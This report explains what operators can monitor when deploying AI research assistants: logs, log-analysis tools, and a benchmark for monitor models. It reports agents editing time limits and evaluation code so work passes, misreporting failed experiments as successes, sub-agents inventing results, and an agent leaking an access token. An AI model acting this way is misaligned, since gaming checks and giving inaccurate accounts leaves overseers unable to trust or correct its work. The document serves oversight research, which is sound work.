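# What an operator can usefully monitor when deploying AI research assistants

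## What a research assistant does and what record it leaves

An AI research assistant is an AI agent that works through a research task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and web search. For example, someone might ask it to compare two training methods or look for a counterexample to a conjecture, and some hours later it returns code, tables and a draft of the findings. The operator is the person or team that deploys the assistant, sets its permissions and is responsible for its work. This may be a single doctoral student in a university group or a company platform team that never sees the research question.

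Every AI research assistant has two parts, a large language model and a harness. The model writes text, including requests to act. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the commands and records what happens. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses. The model can open a file or start a training job only through the harness, so the harness is the obvious place to keep a record.

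### From goal to report

A run begins with a goal in ordinary language. The model reads the goal and any context the harness supplies, such as standing instructions and project files, and makes a plan. It then issues a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries out the call or refuses it, and returns the result, which might be a column of scores, an error message or the contents of a file. The model reads the result, often revises the plan, and issues the next call. The loop ends when the model judges the task finished and writes its report.

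The log records the instructions, tool calls, results and file changes. If the harness keeps it, the log also includes the reasoning text, which is what the model writes before it acts. An explanation the model gives afterwards, when someone asks, does not count as reasoning text.

For Claude Code, Anthropic documents a linked record that follows these steps closely. Each user prompt opens a top-level entry. The model requests and tool calls it leads to appear beneath it, and each tool call has separate timings for the wait for permission and for execution. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's calls appear beneath the call that started it. According to Anthropic, the log in Cowork, its agent for general office work, also records whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already given permission for it.

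The default settings capture much less than this. Claude Code exports no such traces until someone switches them on, and even then it omits the text of prompts, the details of tool inputs and the content of results unless the operator sets three further options. Without those options, an operator can see how many command-line calls the assistant made and how long each took, but not what the calls did. Even with all three on, the traces omit the output of calls that end in an error or that read an image or a PDF, and the harness cuts long outputs at 60 KB by default.

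The draft industry standard similarly leaves content out by default. It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the type of operation and the model provider in every entry, and call for the agent's name and version, the model and a conversation identifier where these are available. Instructions and message history are opt-in. The standard also has fields for the arguments and result of a tool call, so the format can hold a full log. Caution is reasonable because prompts and files can contain personal data or passwords, but an operator who wants to review research needs the content and has to opt in to recording it.

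The log is also limited because a single tool call can do a lot of work. One call can start a script that trains twenty models, and the harness will record it as one command. The operator can see what happened inside only if the log includes the script or the script prints its progress.

The agent can also keep its own record. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an open-source framework that uses written rules to turn general coding agents into research assistants. For each experiment, the agent must add a section to a running report covering the goal, hypothesis, method, files changed, results, analysis and next steps. It also maintains a list of open questions and unverified claims, and saves each experiment as a separate version in Git, the standard version-control system. The resulting record resembles a laboratory notebook and is far easier to read than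 a list of tool calls. Its weakness is that the agent decides what to include. Zimmer and colleagues added the rule "record everything" after agents ran experiments, kept the results only in the model's working context, and lost them when the harness compressed or cleared that context.

### The gap between goal and execution

A log is worth keeping because what the assistant did can differ from what the operator asked for. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this difference the goal-plan-execution gap. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The agent first turns a goal into a plan, and may misread the request or fill in a missing detail with a wrong assumption. It then turns the plan into actions, and may lose context, mishandle an unusual case or take a shortcut to finish the task.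 A better model makes these failures rarer, but in Passi and Singh's view it will not eliminate them, and a system that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise because people stop expecting errors.

Older automation raised the problem less sharply because a person using a tool to carry out a fixed procedure delegates only action. A person who gives an agent a goal also delegates the judgement about which procedure to follow, which Passi and Singh call discretion. One of the failures they cite to illustrate the goal-plan-execution gap comes from the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate the whole research process. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the developers expected the system to make them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The goal was sound, but the system tried to reach it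 in a way the developers did not want.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about sixteen when the model also made most of the planning decisions. The percentages are rough because a model judged who made the decisions by reading transcripts. They also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person sends another prompt every few minutes or so. An assistant that works through the night on one instruction presumably makes a larger share of both kinds of decision.

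This matters more in research than in, say, booking travel, because decisions about how to carry out research are often decisions about evidence. A programmer may see which rows count as errors, which test to run and when to stop tuning as details of execution, but these choices determine whether a scientific claim stands.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for overseeing such a system effectively. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its outputs, intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools. Control is the power to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means stepping in, during or after the run, to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three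 conditions, since an operator must be able to tell when it is needed.

In the systems studied, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The evidence is qualitative and does not measure how much each condition contributes, but the conditions are still useful as a checklist. For example, a log supports observation only if the reader knows enough to interpret it.

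### From approving each step to looking in now and then

How much an operator needs from the log depends on how often a person looks at the work in progress. Zimmer and colleagues sort AI-assisted research into five levels, and a single project can involve more than one.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers questions about concepts, literature and ideas | Asks and evaluates |
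| 2 | Typist | Writes code and text but runs nothing | Reviews every output and decides |
| 3 | Collaborator | Writes, runs and corrects code for one task at a time | Reviews each finished task and assigns the next |
| 4 | Research associate | Runs a series of experiments under an agreed plan | Steers and audits |

The main change comes between Level 3 and Level 4. At Level 3 the agent stops after each task and waits for the researcher to look at the result. At Level 4 the researcher supplies a question, data and earlier work, answers the agent's clarifying questions and approves a plan. The agent then repeatedly plans, runs, evaluates and records experiments for hours or days. The researcher occasionally opens the report and changes the priorities while the agent keeps working. In the longest session Zimmer and colleagues describe, the agent worked for over twenty hours without human intervention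 on variants of an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. A project of that kind produced more than 40 documented experiments.

In early use, the framework's agents kept pausing to ask whether they should continue, so one of its ten rules requires them to finish everything that needs no input from the user and to report once. This makes sense if the agents are meant to work overnight, but it also removes moments when a researcher would have looked at the work.

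Live monitoring means checking a run while someone can still change or stop it, while post-run review means reading the log and outputs after the agent has finished. The two differ in detection delay, the time between an action and when someone who can respond learns of it. If a researcher checks every four hours and recognises any error at the next check, the delay averages two hours and can reach four. With post-run review alone, an error in the first hour of a twenty-hour run goes undetected for at least nineteen hours.

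Commercial tools have moved in the same direction. Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or modified a file. Each request was an approval gate, a point where the agent cannot continue until a person agrees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users grew tired of clicking and stopped paying close attention. In August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default instead of these requests for individual and team subscribers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. These figures come from the vendor, and the 97% does not by itself prove inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more readily with a plan than with a single command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy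 rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often.

### An invented run

In this invented example, an operator asks an assistant whether a set of new features improves a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories. The assistant loads 6,000 rows of data and drops 412 that have missing values, which leaves 5,588. It trains the existing classifier, the baseline, with 5 different settings, and the best of them reaches 81.2% accuracy. It trains the version with the new features, the candidate, with 20 settings, and the best of those reaches 83.0%. It writes the scores to the group's shared results file, overwriting what was there. Then it reports a gain of 1.8 percentage points without mentioning that it dropped rows or that it tried more settings for the candidate than for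 the baseline.

Zimmer and colleagues saw a similar case, in which an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation". The change happened to improve the agent's scores and gave it an unfair advantage over the baseline methods.

A consequential decision is a choice that the agent makes unasked and that changes what the result means or what happens outside the run. Dropping the rows, searching unequally and overwriting the file are all examples, but overwriting the file is the most urgent. The operator can put back the rows and repeat the search the next morning with some extra computing time. The old contents of the shared file may be gone unless someone kept a copy, and a colleague may already have used the new ones.

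Three questions arise about this run, and they need different evidence.

The candidate might not beat the baseline by about 1.8 points in a fair comparison. The unequal search alone could produce part of the gain. Even if the new features are worthless and every setting has the same true accuracy, the measured scores will vary because of noise. If that noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 5 scores will be on average 1.16 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 points above it. The candidate would then win by an average of 0.7 points because it had more tries. In practice, the scores would share much of their noise if the assistant measured them on the same rows, which would shrink this effect. But settings also differ in real quality, and twenty tries are more likely than five to find a good one. The dropped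 rows, which are 6.9% of the data, are another concern. If missing values are common among the difficult cases, both accuracy figures are too high. The operator can spot these possible problems in the log, but finding out whether the result holds requires running the comparison again, with equal searches and with test data that played no part in choosing the settings.

A full log provides most of the evidence for judging whether the procedure was sound. A reviewer with the scripts can find the line that drops incomplete rows and can count 5 settings against 20, even if the assistant ran each search as a single tool call. With the default recording, the reviewer would see two long commands and no contents. Passi and Singh distinguish between a method and an agent's working. A method is an agreed and often validated way of doing a task, so that others can trust, reproduce or contest the result.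 An agent's working is the path it happened to take, including shortcuts, and a correct output does not turn that path into a method. The rules that Zimmer and colleagues give their agents allow an experiment to change only one thing. This comparison changed both the features and the amount of tuning, so it fails under those rules even if a fair rerun produces exactly 1.8 points again.

The log doesn't record the assistant's intent, meaning the aim or belief that led it to tune the candidate more than the baseline. The assistant may have judged that the candidate needed more tuning because it has more features. It may have copied the 5 baseline settings from an old script, or kept searching until the candidate looked good enough to report. All of these could produce the same tool calls, so the operator has to infer the intent. If the cause was an old script, a clearer instruction will probably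 fix it. If the assistant searched until it got a favourable number, the operator has reason to recheck its other results too.

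## Recording every action and reviewing the run afterwards

The simplest way to oversee a research assistant is to record everything it does and read the record once it has finished. Nobody has to watch the run or decide beforehand which steps will matter, and the assistant doesn't have to wait for approval. According to Passi and Singh, researchers, policymakers and companies discuss this form of oversight more than any other.

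*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to gain visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an AI agent, and can point to a particular one. It might be a header on a request to an outside service or a watermark on an image, and it can include details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. If an assistant overwrites a shared results file, a colleague can use the identifier to find out whose assistant did it. Real-time monitoring automatically flags or blocks an action as it happens. It suits clear rules, such as a usage cap or a ban on a particular tool, and can work without storing anything. Activity logs keep the agent's inputs and outputs so that an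 investigator can later trace a problem to its cause.

The best argument for complete logs is that they let a reviewer ask questions nobody thought of during the run. A monitor has to decide on the spot, so it catches only the problems it can recognise at that moment. Chan and colleagues add that some effects appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long afterwards. This is likely in research, where a reader may question a figure a year after the assistant produced it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside services log the requests they receive from agents, which would give investigators a second record to compare with the first. Their paper is a proposal with no experiments, and they call for further study before anyone adopts the measures, partly because detailed logs reduce privacy.

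In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) and compared their findings with reports from organisations that evaluate AI models. They argue that a pass or fail mark hides too much, because agents can earn it in very different ways. For example, an agent may fix a bug by working out its cause or by copying the repair from the project's version history. Some agents asked to reproduce a figure read text files instead of running the scripts.

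Better tests would catch some shortcuts, but designers cannot anticipate all of them, and more capable agents will probably find more inventive ones. Logs can also show that a score is too low. In an airline customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found errors and ambiguities in the tasks that had led testers to understate, by nearly 50%, how reliably frontier agents succeed in all of five attempts. These cases cannot establish how often outcome scores mislead, but they show that a score can overstate or understate an agent's performance, and that neither error can be detected from the score alone.

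### What a research log should contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs (everything the agent starts with), execution (every step it takes) and outputs (what it hands in, together with any grading). For a research assistant, this gives roughly the fields below, where sub-agents are agents that the assistant starts to do part of the work.

| Part | Field | What a reviewer can check |
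|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Model and harness versions, with settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Inputs | All instructions, including standing rules and project files | Whether the assistant broke a rule or never received it |
| Inputs | Tools, permissions and budgets | What the assistant could reach, and whether it stayed within its limits |
| Inputs | Data files and their versions | Which rows the analysis started from |
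| Execution | Every tool call in full, including scripts | Which procedure the assistant followed, down to the line that drops incomplete rows |
| Execution | Results and error messages | Whether the reported numbers match what the code returned, and whether an error came before a change of plan |
| Execution | File changes, with the earlier versions | What the assistant overwrote and how to restore it |
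| Execution | Messages and approvals from people | Which decisions a person made |
| Execution | Instructions to sub-agents and their replies | Whether a sub-agent's report matches its work |
| Execution | Points where the harness shortened or reset the model's working context | Whether the assistant lost an instruction before breaking it |
| Execution | Reasoning text, where the harness keeps it | Which options the model wrote about before it acted |
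| Execution | Time, tokens and computing used | Where the effort went and how much budget remained |
| Outputs | Every draft and result file, with any reviews or grades | Which results the assistant left out of its report |

The fields a reviewer needs depend on the question they are trying to answer. The execution fields may be enough to see whether an assistant can carry out some step. To judge whether it broke a rule, the reviewer also needs every instruction the model received. The instructions can be hard to reassemble because they come from the task, the harness and the company that provides the model. The operator has to choose which fields to record before the run starts, because a reviewer can't recover a script that wasn't saved.

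### Notes the agent writes itself

The operator should keep the harness's log separate from any account the agent writes itself, such as the running report in Zimmer and colleagues' framework. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning idea to a finished paper using a chain of six AI agents and Claude Code, which ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

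At the end of each session, Claude Code had to write a note listing the tasks it had finished, its technical decisions and the reasons for them, and the exact names of the files it had created or changed. The prompt told it to add a new entry without deleting, overwriting or summarising earlier ones, and to leave out plans for the next session. The notes served as memory for later sessions and as a record for reviewers, including the agent's stated reasons, which tool calls lack. At first, the drawback was keeping them organised as the notes grew longer and the files multiplied.

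Accuracy was the more serious problem. When the models evaluated their experiments, they repeatedly reported success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra attributed this to the models relying on report files written during the experiments instead of examining the raw logs. In one attempt, a training job hit its limits with 1% of its steps complete. The agent then replaced the method under study with a simpler one and presented the change as an efficiency gain. A session note might describe this as a sensible technical decision. The raw log also includes the 1% figure, from which a reviewer can see that the experiment never tested the original idea.

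Trehan and Chopra recommend logging everything, including the agents' own files, but evaluating results from the raw logs, statistics and original data. Their evidence is thin, since they ran four projects without controlled comparisons and identified failures by observation. The advice is still sound, because the agents decide what goes into their files. An operator can use those files to find the relevant parts of the log, then rely on the log as evidence.

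The log should also be stored where the agent cannot change it, because the agent may not follow an instruction not to delete old entries. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how well they had done.

### One fly for the whole group

A case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows that the record can be useful to a reviewer even when the results look correct. At the computational biology laboratory, the agent had to compare the forward speeds of fruit flies when a small LED was on and when it was off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its values for light on, light off and the difference were all within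 the benchmark's tolerance. The scientists initially believed that the agent had succeeded.

The team reviewed how the agent had reached those values and found that it had skipped the per-fly step. It had chosen one fly with a heavily labelled track and in effect copied that fly's data for the rest. This fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Passi and Singh quote the verdict "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

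An example with invented numbers shows how easily luck can produce such a pass. Suppose the flies' average speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 mm per second, and the benchmark accepts any answer within 1 mm per second of the true mean. The average of 25 flies has a standard deviation of 0.4 mm per second and will pass about 99% of the time. A single fly chosen at random will pass about 38% of the time, so a check on that one number would often accept the wrong procedure.

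The shortcut also removes the variation between flies. If every fly in the analysis is a copy of the same fly, any error bar or significance test based on that variation is meaningless, even if the average happens to be right.

The laboratory could have caught this particular shortcut by asking for each fly's averages as well as the summary. That would be a sensible addition to the task and take little effort, but someone would have had to expect the shortcut first. The team had not expected it, and were able to find it because they had the record.

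### What the logs of two research projects revealed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied log analysis to whole research projects. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect harmful changes in the data that reaches a model for tabular data. Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1 out of 6.

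The reviewers could recognise weak data and poor reasoning from the papers alone, but to find out how the projects had gone wrong, Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found that both agents had stopped exploring very early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. The table-data agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but did not change its approach again. Its paper presented a thorough negative result, and a reader would not know how briefly the agent had looked for a positive one.

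Both agents also spent less than half of their model budget. The log records their budget checks, so a lack of information does not explain the underspending. An automated reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In their final reports, they cited a more favourable verdict that a lenient outside reviewing tool had given to early drafts.

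Two findings concerned safety. In one run, the agent committed an access token, which works much like a password, to the project's code repository. Sub-agents also invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five, so none of these results reached a final draft. An operator can learn from this that the paper was accurate on those points because of the double-checking, and that without the same instruction, the next project might not catch such errors.

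The review also found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion, although seven of eleven colleagues whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics. A reviewer needs a fairly complete log to reach that finding, because a gap could contain an experiment that the agent left out.

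Some of the problems came from the harness, OpenClaw. A fault in it forced 14 session resets in the table-data project and five in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the results, since both projects failed in similar ways. Still, a reviewer without a record of the resets could easily blame the model for forgetting context that a reset had removed.

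It was unclear from the log why the agents gave up on ideas so soon. The coauthors variously blamed a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to lock into an early belief. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than other failures, and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They released the logs of one project so that others could check their reading, but withheld the other project's logs because the original paper was not yet public.

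### Too much to read

The main objection to complete logs is their length. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which five agents divide up planning, writing code, running it, handling files and browsing the web. The researchers asked the system which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log was 7,230 words long.

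An attentive person could read that in about half an hour, which is long for one trivia question but manageable. Research runs are far longer. One run of the table-data project generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. At roughly three words to every four tokens, that is nearly ten million words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read the record of a project that lasted less than a week. The relevant information is also scattered across plans, tool calls and stored memory. Passi and Singh ask whether users can make sense of it without the audit becoming a cumbersome project of its own.

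Several groups accept the objection and have responded with software for reading logs. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes transcripts as too large for experts to review consistently and proposes a method that sorts them into evidence for an expert. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) proposes keeping a permanent list of events and continually condensing it into a summary of the run's current state, with different views for the agent and the person watching.

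*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, and Meridian Labs. It takes a finished run and numbers each of the model's outputs as a turn. The numbers show only the order of the turns, so neighbouring turns may be seconds or hours apart.

Programs called scanners then go through the transcript. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as messages from the operator, the tokens used in each turn and the points where the harness shortened the model's context. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing, with categories the analyst has defined. Transect stores the results in tables and displays them as layers on one timeline. Each label links to the turns it came from, so a reviewer who doubts a label can read the original text.

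Pilditch and colleagues tested the package on the 13-million-token run. The main agent had made 554 tool calls, started sub-agents 79 times and received 57 messages from its human operator. Sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues say the model was Claude Opus 4.7, while Kirgis and colleagues report that their OpenClaw runs used Opus 4.8. This difference illustrates why a log needs to record the model version.

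In the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch setting up permissions and tools. It then alternated between building and running tests, and ended by repeatedly drafting and reviewing the manuscript. Transect counted 14.5 million tokens of new work, including text the agents read for the first time. Self-review took 7.8 million of these and writing the manuscript 2.9 million, together about three quarters of the total. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000, or 0.15%. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judging model labelled 56 as reflecting on progress and only two as forming a hypothesis.

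The same tables prompted Pilditch and colleagues to check the references. They could not find 18 of the agent's 46 references in any of three registries of published work, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference, but the missing entries give a reviewer a short list that takes an afternoon to check instead of 17 weeks.

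These findings fit the earlier conclusion that the agents wrote thorough negative papers with few new ideas, but they do not identify the cause. The agent may have favoured practical tasks and writing, the harness may have supported scientific work badly, or the model may have done some of its reasoning outside the recorded transcript. Pilditch and colleagues suggest changing the setup, for instance by making the agent compare several ideas before drafting, and then checking new runs against the old ones.

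### Labels made by a model

Transect has a language model do most of the reading, which gives the analyst a lot of latitude in choosing the judging model, the categories, how much text each label covers, and the statistics. Each choice can be reasonable and still affect the conclusion. Scientists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and they are a well-known reason published findings fail to replicate.

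The count of two hypotheses is an example. The judging model could give each output only one main label, so it would label a progress review as reflection even if the review contained a new idea. It also labelled only the main agent's outputs, although sub-agents did most of the work. In both outputs labelled as forming a hypothesis, the main agent was handing theoretical work to a sub-agent, and any ideas the sub-agent then had were not counted. An analyst who allowed several labels per output or also labelled the sub-agents' turns might report many more hypotheses from the same run. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss diffuse activity of this kind, and they treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

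Pilditch and colleagues had the judging model label every output five times. It gave the same label all five times for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The labels varied for the other 106, which is over fifty times the number of outputs labelled as hypotheses. Labels for reflection and for interpreting evidence were among the less stable. Repeated agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times. To measure accuracy, they would need to compare the labels with those of human experts working independently, which they have not yet done for this run.

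Some of the latitude comes from default settings that an operator may never look at. When a task has several attempts, Transect analyses the earliest successful one unless the user chooses otherwise, which is a poor default for someone looking for failures. Its standard label for a sub-agent describes what the main agent asked for, so a sub-agent that is asked for a literature survey but spends its whole run debugging is still labelled "literature survey". The built-in scanner that divides a run into phases reads message excerpts of at most 300 characters, and some turns inherit the label of an earlier one.

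The remedies come from ordinary scientific practice. Pilditch and colleagues advise analysts to fix the categories before comparing runs and to test them on transcripts that weren't used to develop them. Transect saves the judging model's settings and answers so that others can inspect them, and its tools help the analyst test whether renaming a category changes the labels. The analyst still has latitude, but anyone who wants to dispute the result can see the choices behind it.

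How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to claim. As Kirgis and colleagues point out in their case for log analysis, an operator searching for a rare and serious event, such as a deleted database, needs only a few confirmed incidents. A person can check each one against the log, so false alarms do little harm and the main danger is a missed case. A claim about frequency, such as "this assistant rarely forms hypotheses", depends on every label in the count. Transect's labels are useful for deciding which turns to read, but an operator who wants to quote the totals should first have an expert label a sample by hand.

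## Showing the operator only the decisions that need judgement

Software such as Transect helps a reviewer search a long log, but the reviewer still has to decide what to look for. Supporters of another approach start from the fact that an operator can't pay attention to the whole log. They want a display that shows only the few things in a run that a person could act on, with everything else kept in the log for anyone who needs it.

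Passi and Singh call this actionable transparency and contrast it with exhaustive transparency. They observe that many interfaces show whatever the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling list of tool calls. Even an accurate list may not help the operator notice that the agent has kept a made-up figure from a tool's output. They recommend that designers start with what the person needs to notice, then decide how much detail to show and when. An expert doing high-stakes work probably needs detailed records of actions and tools, while a novice may do better with automatic alerts and simple summaries.

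There is some evidence that people run short of attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement fell as the task went on. AI auditors can also miss what matters, even with a complete record. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), they checked 50 claims from each of three research agents, using the agents' own records, and missed some errors. The paper concludes that a record is useful only if the relevant evidence is easy to find and to tell apart from the rest.

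### Two legs on a plot

One example of a good cue comes from the computational biology laboratory in Passi and Singh's fieldwork. In one task, an agent must label a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is moving through the air. Tracking software has already saved the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent has to convert these positions into velocities, smooth them, and apply a rule that separates swing from stance. Without smoothing, noise would make the labels flicker between the two.

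The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, uses simple plots to check whether the analysis still matches the behaviour. One shows the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, Ryo can see at a glance that something went wrong at an earlier step.

Another plot shows the smoothed speed of a leg with a dotted line at 20 millimetres per second. The leg counts as planted below the line and moving above it. A trained classifier could use posture and neighbouring frames instead, and Ryo accepts that this might be equally valid. The threshold is more practical because he can see the rule and the signal together.

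The labels also make sense only while the fly is walking, since a grooming fly moves its legs too. A second file records whether the fly is walking in each frame, and the plot shades the walking periods. The agent should label only the shaded parts, so the two files have to line up in time.

A small error can get through here because Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, the legs still alternate, and the shading still appears in roughly the right places.

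The plot would not reveal the shift. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera records 100 frames a second and the fly takes ten steps a second. Each step lasts ten frames and includes two changes of label, from stance to swing and back. A one-frame shift mislabels one frame at each change, so 20% of the labels are wrong, but on a two-second plot the labels move by only 0.5% of the plot's width.

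Ryo's cues work well for catching errors that change the shape of the picture. To catch the indexing error, he would need another cue, such as the frame number each file records for when the fly starts walking. That cue would take one line on a display, but someone has to know the risk exists before they can ask for the cue.

### A benchmark for choosing decisions

Ryo knows his method well enough to choose the cues by hand, but an operator who supervises many kinds of task would need software to choose them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test how well language models can do this. They ask a model, which they call a monitor, to read the agent's work, identify consequential decisions and cite the evidence, so that a person can check them. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

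SpecGAP covers omitted requirements. Each example starts with a software project and a detailed document describing what the software should do. Sun and colleagues delete 484 important conditions in total, four or five from most documents, and check that the remaining text does not reveal them. One deleted condition is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document does not specify, and write a question for the user whose answer would settle what the code should do.

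SilentSwap covers changes that pass the existing tests. The document stays intact, but the code contains five changes that contradict it, such as scoring answers by similarity in meaning when the document requires an exact match. To show that each change is real, Sun and colleagues write an extra test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. They also run that test with the other four changes present, to make sure none of those causes the failure. The monitor has no access to these tests.

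FeedbackTrace uses real conversations in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up when the programmer wanted to keep it. Sun and colleagues cut off the record just before the objection and ask the monitor which decision the programmer should confirm. This is the closest of the three parts to an operator's situation, but it includes only decisions that a programmer noticed and objected to, so it misses any that changed the result unnoticed.

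Each of the three parts has three scores between 0 and 1. Fixed rules calculate three of the nine scores, and two language models judge the other six.

| Part | Score | What earns credit | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Finding the omitted requirements without adding false ones | Models |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Asking a question that would settle the requirement | Models |
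| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Citing the code that implements the requirement | Rules |
| SilentSwap | Localization score | Citing the changed lines, averaged over five changes | Rules |
| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | 1 for five correct locations, 0.5 for three or four | Models |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | 1 for five correct descriptions, 0.5 for four | Models |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | 1 for naming the same decision, 0.5 for part of it | Models |
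| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | 1 for valid, direct and sufficient evidence, 0.5 for evidence that is only valid | Models |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Citing at least one of the one or two reference items | Rules |

An F1 score combines precision, the share of the monitor's findings that are right, with recall, the share of the true answers it found. Suppose a document lacks five requirements and the monitor reports four findings, of which two match fully and one counts as half a match. The matches add up to 2.5, so precision is 2.5/4 = 0.625 and recall is 2.5/5 = 0.5. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.56.

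Models drafted many of the reference answers, and people corrected them. Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the final answers in each part, so the answers seem fairly reliable as judgements about software.

### Grouping the evidence before a model judges it

Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to help the monitor. Software builds the graph using fixed rules, without a language model. The graph reorganises the record so that related evidence appears together, and the monitor still makes the judgement.

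The software first divides the record into small pieces of evidence. In an agent's log, a piece is either one paragraph of the agent's writing or one tool call with its result. Each piece keeps its original text and an identifier, so a person can trace it back to the log.

The software then groups pieces that belong to the same activity into a behaviour. For a log, a behaviour consists of a demand, the actions taken in response and what the agent reported. For code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The software then puts behaviours that concern the same task or function into a larger group. It links these groups when, for example, one function calls another or one task refers back to an earlier one.

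Finally, the software shows the monitor a view of the graph. For a log, the monitor sees every task in order, with the current one marked. Code may be too long to read in full, so the software ranks the files by how closely they match the task document. The monitor chooses files from that list and receives the relevant functions and their immediate neighbours in the graph.

In the invented run from the start of the report, the demand would be the operator's question about the new features. The actions would include the two searches and the script that dropped incomplete rows. The response would be the claim that the new features improve accuracy. Reading all three side by side makes it easier to see that the claim leaves out the dropped rows. The graph doesn't mark those rows as important, so the monitor still has to recognise that they are.

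### Results with and without the graph

Sun and colleagues tested eight models with the graph and without it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| Measure | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements found (semantic F1) | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| Silent changes located (localization score) | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| Silent changes described (change correctness) | 0.598 | 0.598 |
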